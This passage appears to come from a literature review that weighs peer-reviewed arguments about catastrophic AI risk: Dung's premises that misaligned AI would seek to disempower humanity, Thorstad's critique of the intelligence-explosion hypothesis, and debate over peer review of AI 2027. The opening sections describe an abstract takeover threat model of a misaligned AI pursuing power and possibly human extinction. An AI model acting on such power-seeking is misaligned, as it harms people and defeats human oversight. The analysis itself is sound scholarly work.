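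**Premise 4.** Dung relies here on the thesis that power is useful for nearly any goal, which Thorstad's later paper on power-seeking disputes. Dung argues that an AI system will try to disempower humanity if it believes that it can, that doing so would serve its goals, and that it would give up little by trying. He expects all three to hold for most misaligned systems. The best objection he considers is that AI systems, like people, might have many competing drives, some of which put them off seeking power. He answers that current training methods specify one thing for a system to maximise, which should produce fewer competing drives than a human mind has. Researchers can test this answer because it is a claim about how training works.

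**Premise 5** is true almost by definition, given the strong sense of "capable". It could be false only because of the date, for example if someone built the AI in 2099 and it won in 2101.

However, the definition causes problems elsewhere in the argument. Dung treats the possibility that a well-behaved AI system would defeat a misaligned one as an objection to premise 3. But by his definition, the misaligned system was never capable of disempowering humanity, because it would have failed if it had tried. Whether a system is capable therefore depends on what else exists at the time. An AI that could overpower the world of 2050 might fail against the better defended world of 2080. Dung's evidence for premise 1 is about AI systems facing only people, but premise 5 requires a system that would beat whatever defences people had by then.

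Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, because an AI system could use the space and resources that people need, and dead people can't interfere with it. He allows that a system which still relied on human labour would have a reason to keep people alive. He intended the paper as a general argument, and it passed peer review as a general argument. It doesn't describe any means of killing people, so it doesn't answer Marcus.

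### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Dung says that his argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more capable than people, but Chin's sudden pathway and Barrett and Baum's tree do need something like one. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a peer-reviewed article in *Philosophical Studies*, that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion.

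He specifies how much growth the hypothesis requires. Its supporters usually have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, or 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a model by Bostrom, it takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months.

Bostrom's model starts from a simple relation:

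Rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Difficulty here means the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Suppose AI systems do all the design work, so that effort grows in step with their intelligence, I. The outcome then depends entirely on what happens to the difficulty:

| Difficulty of the next improvement | Rate of improvement | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | I / I, a constant | Linear |
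| Stays the same | I | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | I × I | Hyperbolic (infinite within a finite time) |

Thorstad expects the difficulty to rise, and he gives four main reasons:

- **Good ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by putting in far more research, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.
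- **One slow part holds up the rest.** If engineers could make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but couldn't speed up the remaining tenth, the program would run only ten times as fast.
- **Physical limits get in the way.** Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **More computing buys less and less.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear gains in performance.

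He adds that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. In 1960, researchers who extended the growth of world population found that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is about 8.3 billion.

He shows that the evidence on the other side is thin. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a more intelligent designer will build a proportionally more intelligent machine, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. That is one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom assumes that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that progress was getting easier, but the effort rose enormously.

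Thorstad's point about linear gains is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. His examples include chess and Go ratings, but under the Elo formula every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. He also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR has since published one, the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every few months. This answers his challenge but doesn't establish the singularity hypothesis, since task length isn't the same as intelligence and companies have been spending far more on computing.

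A much smaller acceleration could also be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast for two years and progress then stalled, the singularity hypothesis would be false, but people would have had two years to adjust to 20 years of change. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers who criticise the idea, takes roughly this position. It grants that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but calls it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

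Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophe don't rely on an intelligence explosion, but he says they face three extra difficulties. Slower progress gives rival systems time to appear and people time to react. Less powerful systems may not be able to cause an existential catastrophe, since even all the world's nuclear weapons probably couldn't. And a danger further in the future is a weaker reason to act now, because later generations will know more about it.

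The second difficulty is hardest for Dung, who supports premise 1 mostly by analogy with other mammals. The two philosophers also disagree about the future price of computing. Dung expects it to keep falling until small groups can build AGI, while Thorstad thinks the trend in chips that lowered it is ending. Both papers passed peer review, but an engineer could say more than the referees about who is right on this factual question.

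### Why so little reaches a journal

McLean and colleagues found that less than a third of the 314 sources in a well-known 2015 survey of catastrophic risks from AGI were peer-reviewed journal articles. One reason is that peer-reviewed publication is slow. Thorstad (2022) made his case in a working paper that November, and the journal accepted the final version 16 months later, in March 2024. Bareis and colleagues also took 16 months from their search to publication, though the journal's review took only about three of those months. If Kokotajlo's team had submitted *AI 2027* to a journal in April 2025 and waited 16 months for acceptance, all its predictions for 2025 would have been out of date before it was published.

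Another obstacle is that few journals cover all the fields that a complete scenario draws on, so authors cut the argument to fit the journal. That helps explain why philosophers have published premises and ergonomists have published studies of road networks. The International Conference on Machine Learning is unusual in accepting position papers, and Kulveit and colleagues published one there.

Incentives also keep the debate informal. Dung observes that universities don't reward academics for carefully refuting blog posts, so few do it. Bloggers then get little academic criticism and have little reason to write for academics. Researchers at think tanks and AI companies mostly don't need journal articles for their careers, and they would rather reach officials quickly than wait to reach philosophers.

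Bareis and colleagues worry about the opposite incentive, and ask whether journals that compete for citations are drawn to sensational claims. They offer no evidence for this, but it would help explain their results. They chose the two databases because they expected strict standards to ensure well-argued papers, but found a literature full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

Some details may be too dangerous to publish. If an author removes them from a scenario about a weapon, referees can't judge the crucial step, but including them means sharing them with strangers. McLean and colleagues found no studies of military AGI and suggest that such work may be confidential or may not deal with risk. Hazardous details can't explain much of the shortage of peer-reviewed scenarios, however, because many pathways to catastrophe don't involve any.

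### What referees add

In a footnote, Thorstad thanks an anonymous referee for pressing him to discuss scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve with more data and computing power. Supporters of rapid progress often cite these laws, so a paper that ignored them would have been easy to dismiss. He also softened the abstract, changing his description of the hypothesis's growth assumptions from "implausible" in the working paper to "undersupported" in the published version. Whether or not a referee asked for that change, it fits his arguments better, since most of them show that the case for an explosion is weak. But he still writes in the published text that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is a much stronger claim.

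Peer reviewers miss factual errors too. Bareis and colleagues say the AI system that mastered Go was Aleph Alpha, which is a German company; they must mean AlphaGo. They also say that California's governor rejected an AI safety bill in August 2024, but he did so in September. Neither error affects their argument, but both were easy to check. Anyone who cites a peer-reviewed scenario for a fact about viruses or power stations should still check that fact.

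McLean and colleagues want more peer-reviewed research because bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on it, so officials may not take a risk seriously if hardly any exists. That seems likely for agencies with formal rules about evidence, but it is less true of politicians. The Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction had not been peer-reviewed, yet Bareis and colleagues recall that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, less than four months after it was published.

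### Should *AI 2027* have gone to a journal?

Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timeline model excellent, and took it as a reason the team should have submitted the work to a journal. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a blog post that partly defends the team, treats this conclusion as strange. AI research moves fast and is often published without peer review, and public criticism had exposed the model's faults within about two months of publication.

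The argument for a journal is that referees would have looked for the faults before publication. This matters because far fewer people will read a critique than read the original story. Most readers can't check a forecasting model, so when they see many pages of supporting analysis, they reasonably assume that somebody else has checked it. An editor would also have decided whether the corrections were good enough, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland could choose which of titotal's points to act on. Titotal could still have criticised the work after review.

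The flawed curve got past more than 100 people who commented before publication, so two or three referees might have missed it too. But a good referee with a background in modelling would probably have noticed it, and an editor could have delayed the paper until the misleading graph was removed.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The timeline model is a technical claim with equations and data, which referees know how to assess. The story depends on events such as a committee's vote, and referees could say little about these beyond whether they make sense. The team could have published the story in April 2025 and sent the model to a journal the same week, much as machine-learning researchers routinely post a preprint while the paper is under review. Most people would have read the story before the referees replied, but the model would have been independently checked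 before the team built its next forecasts on it.
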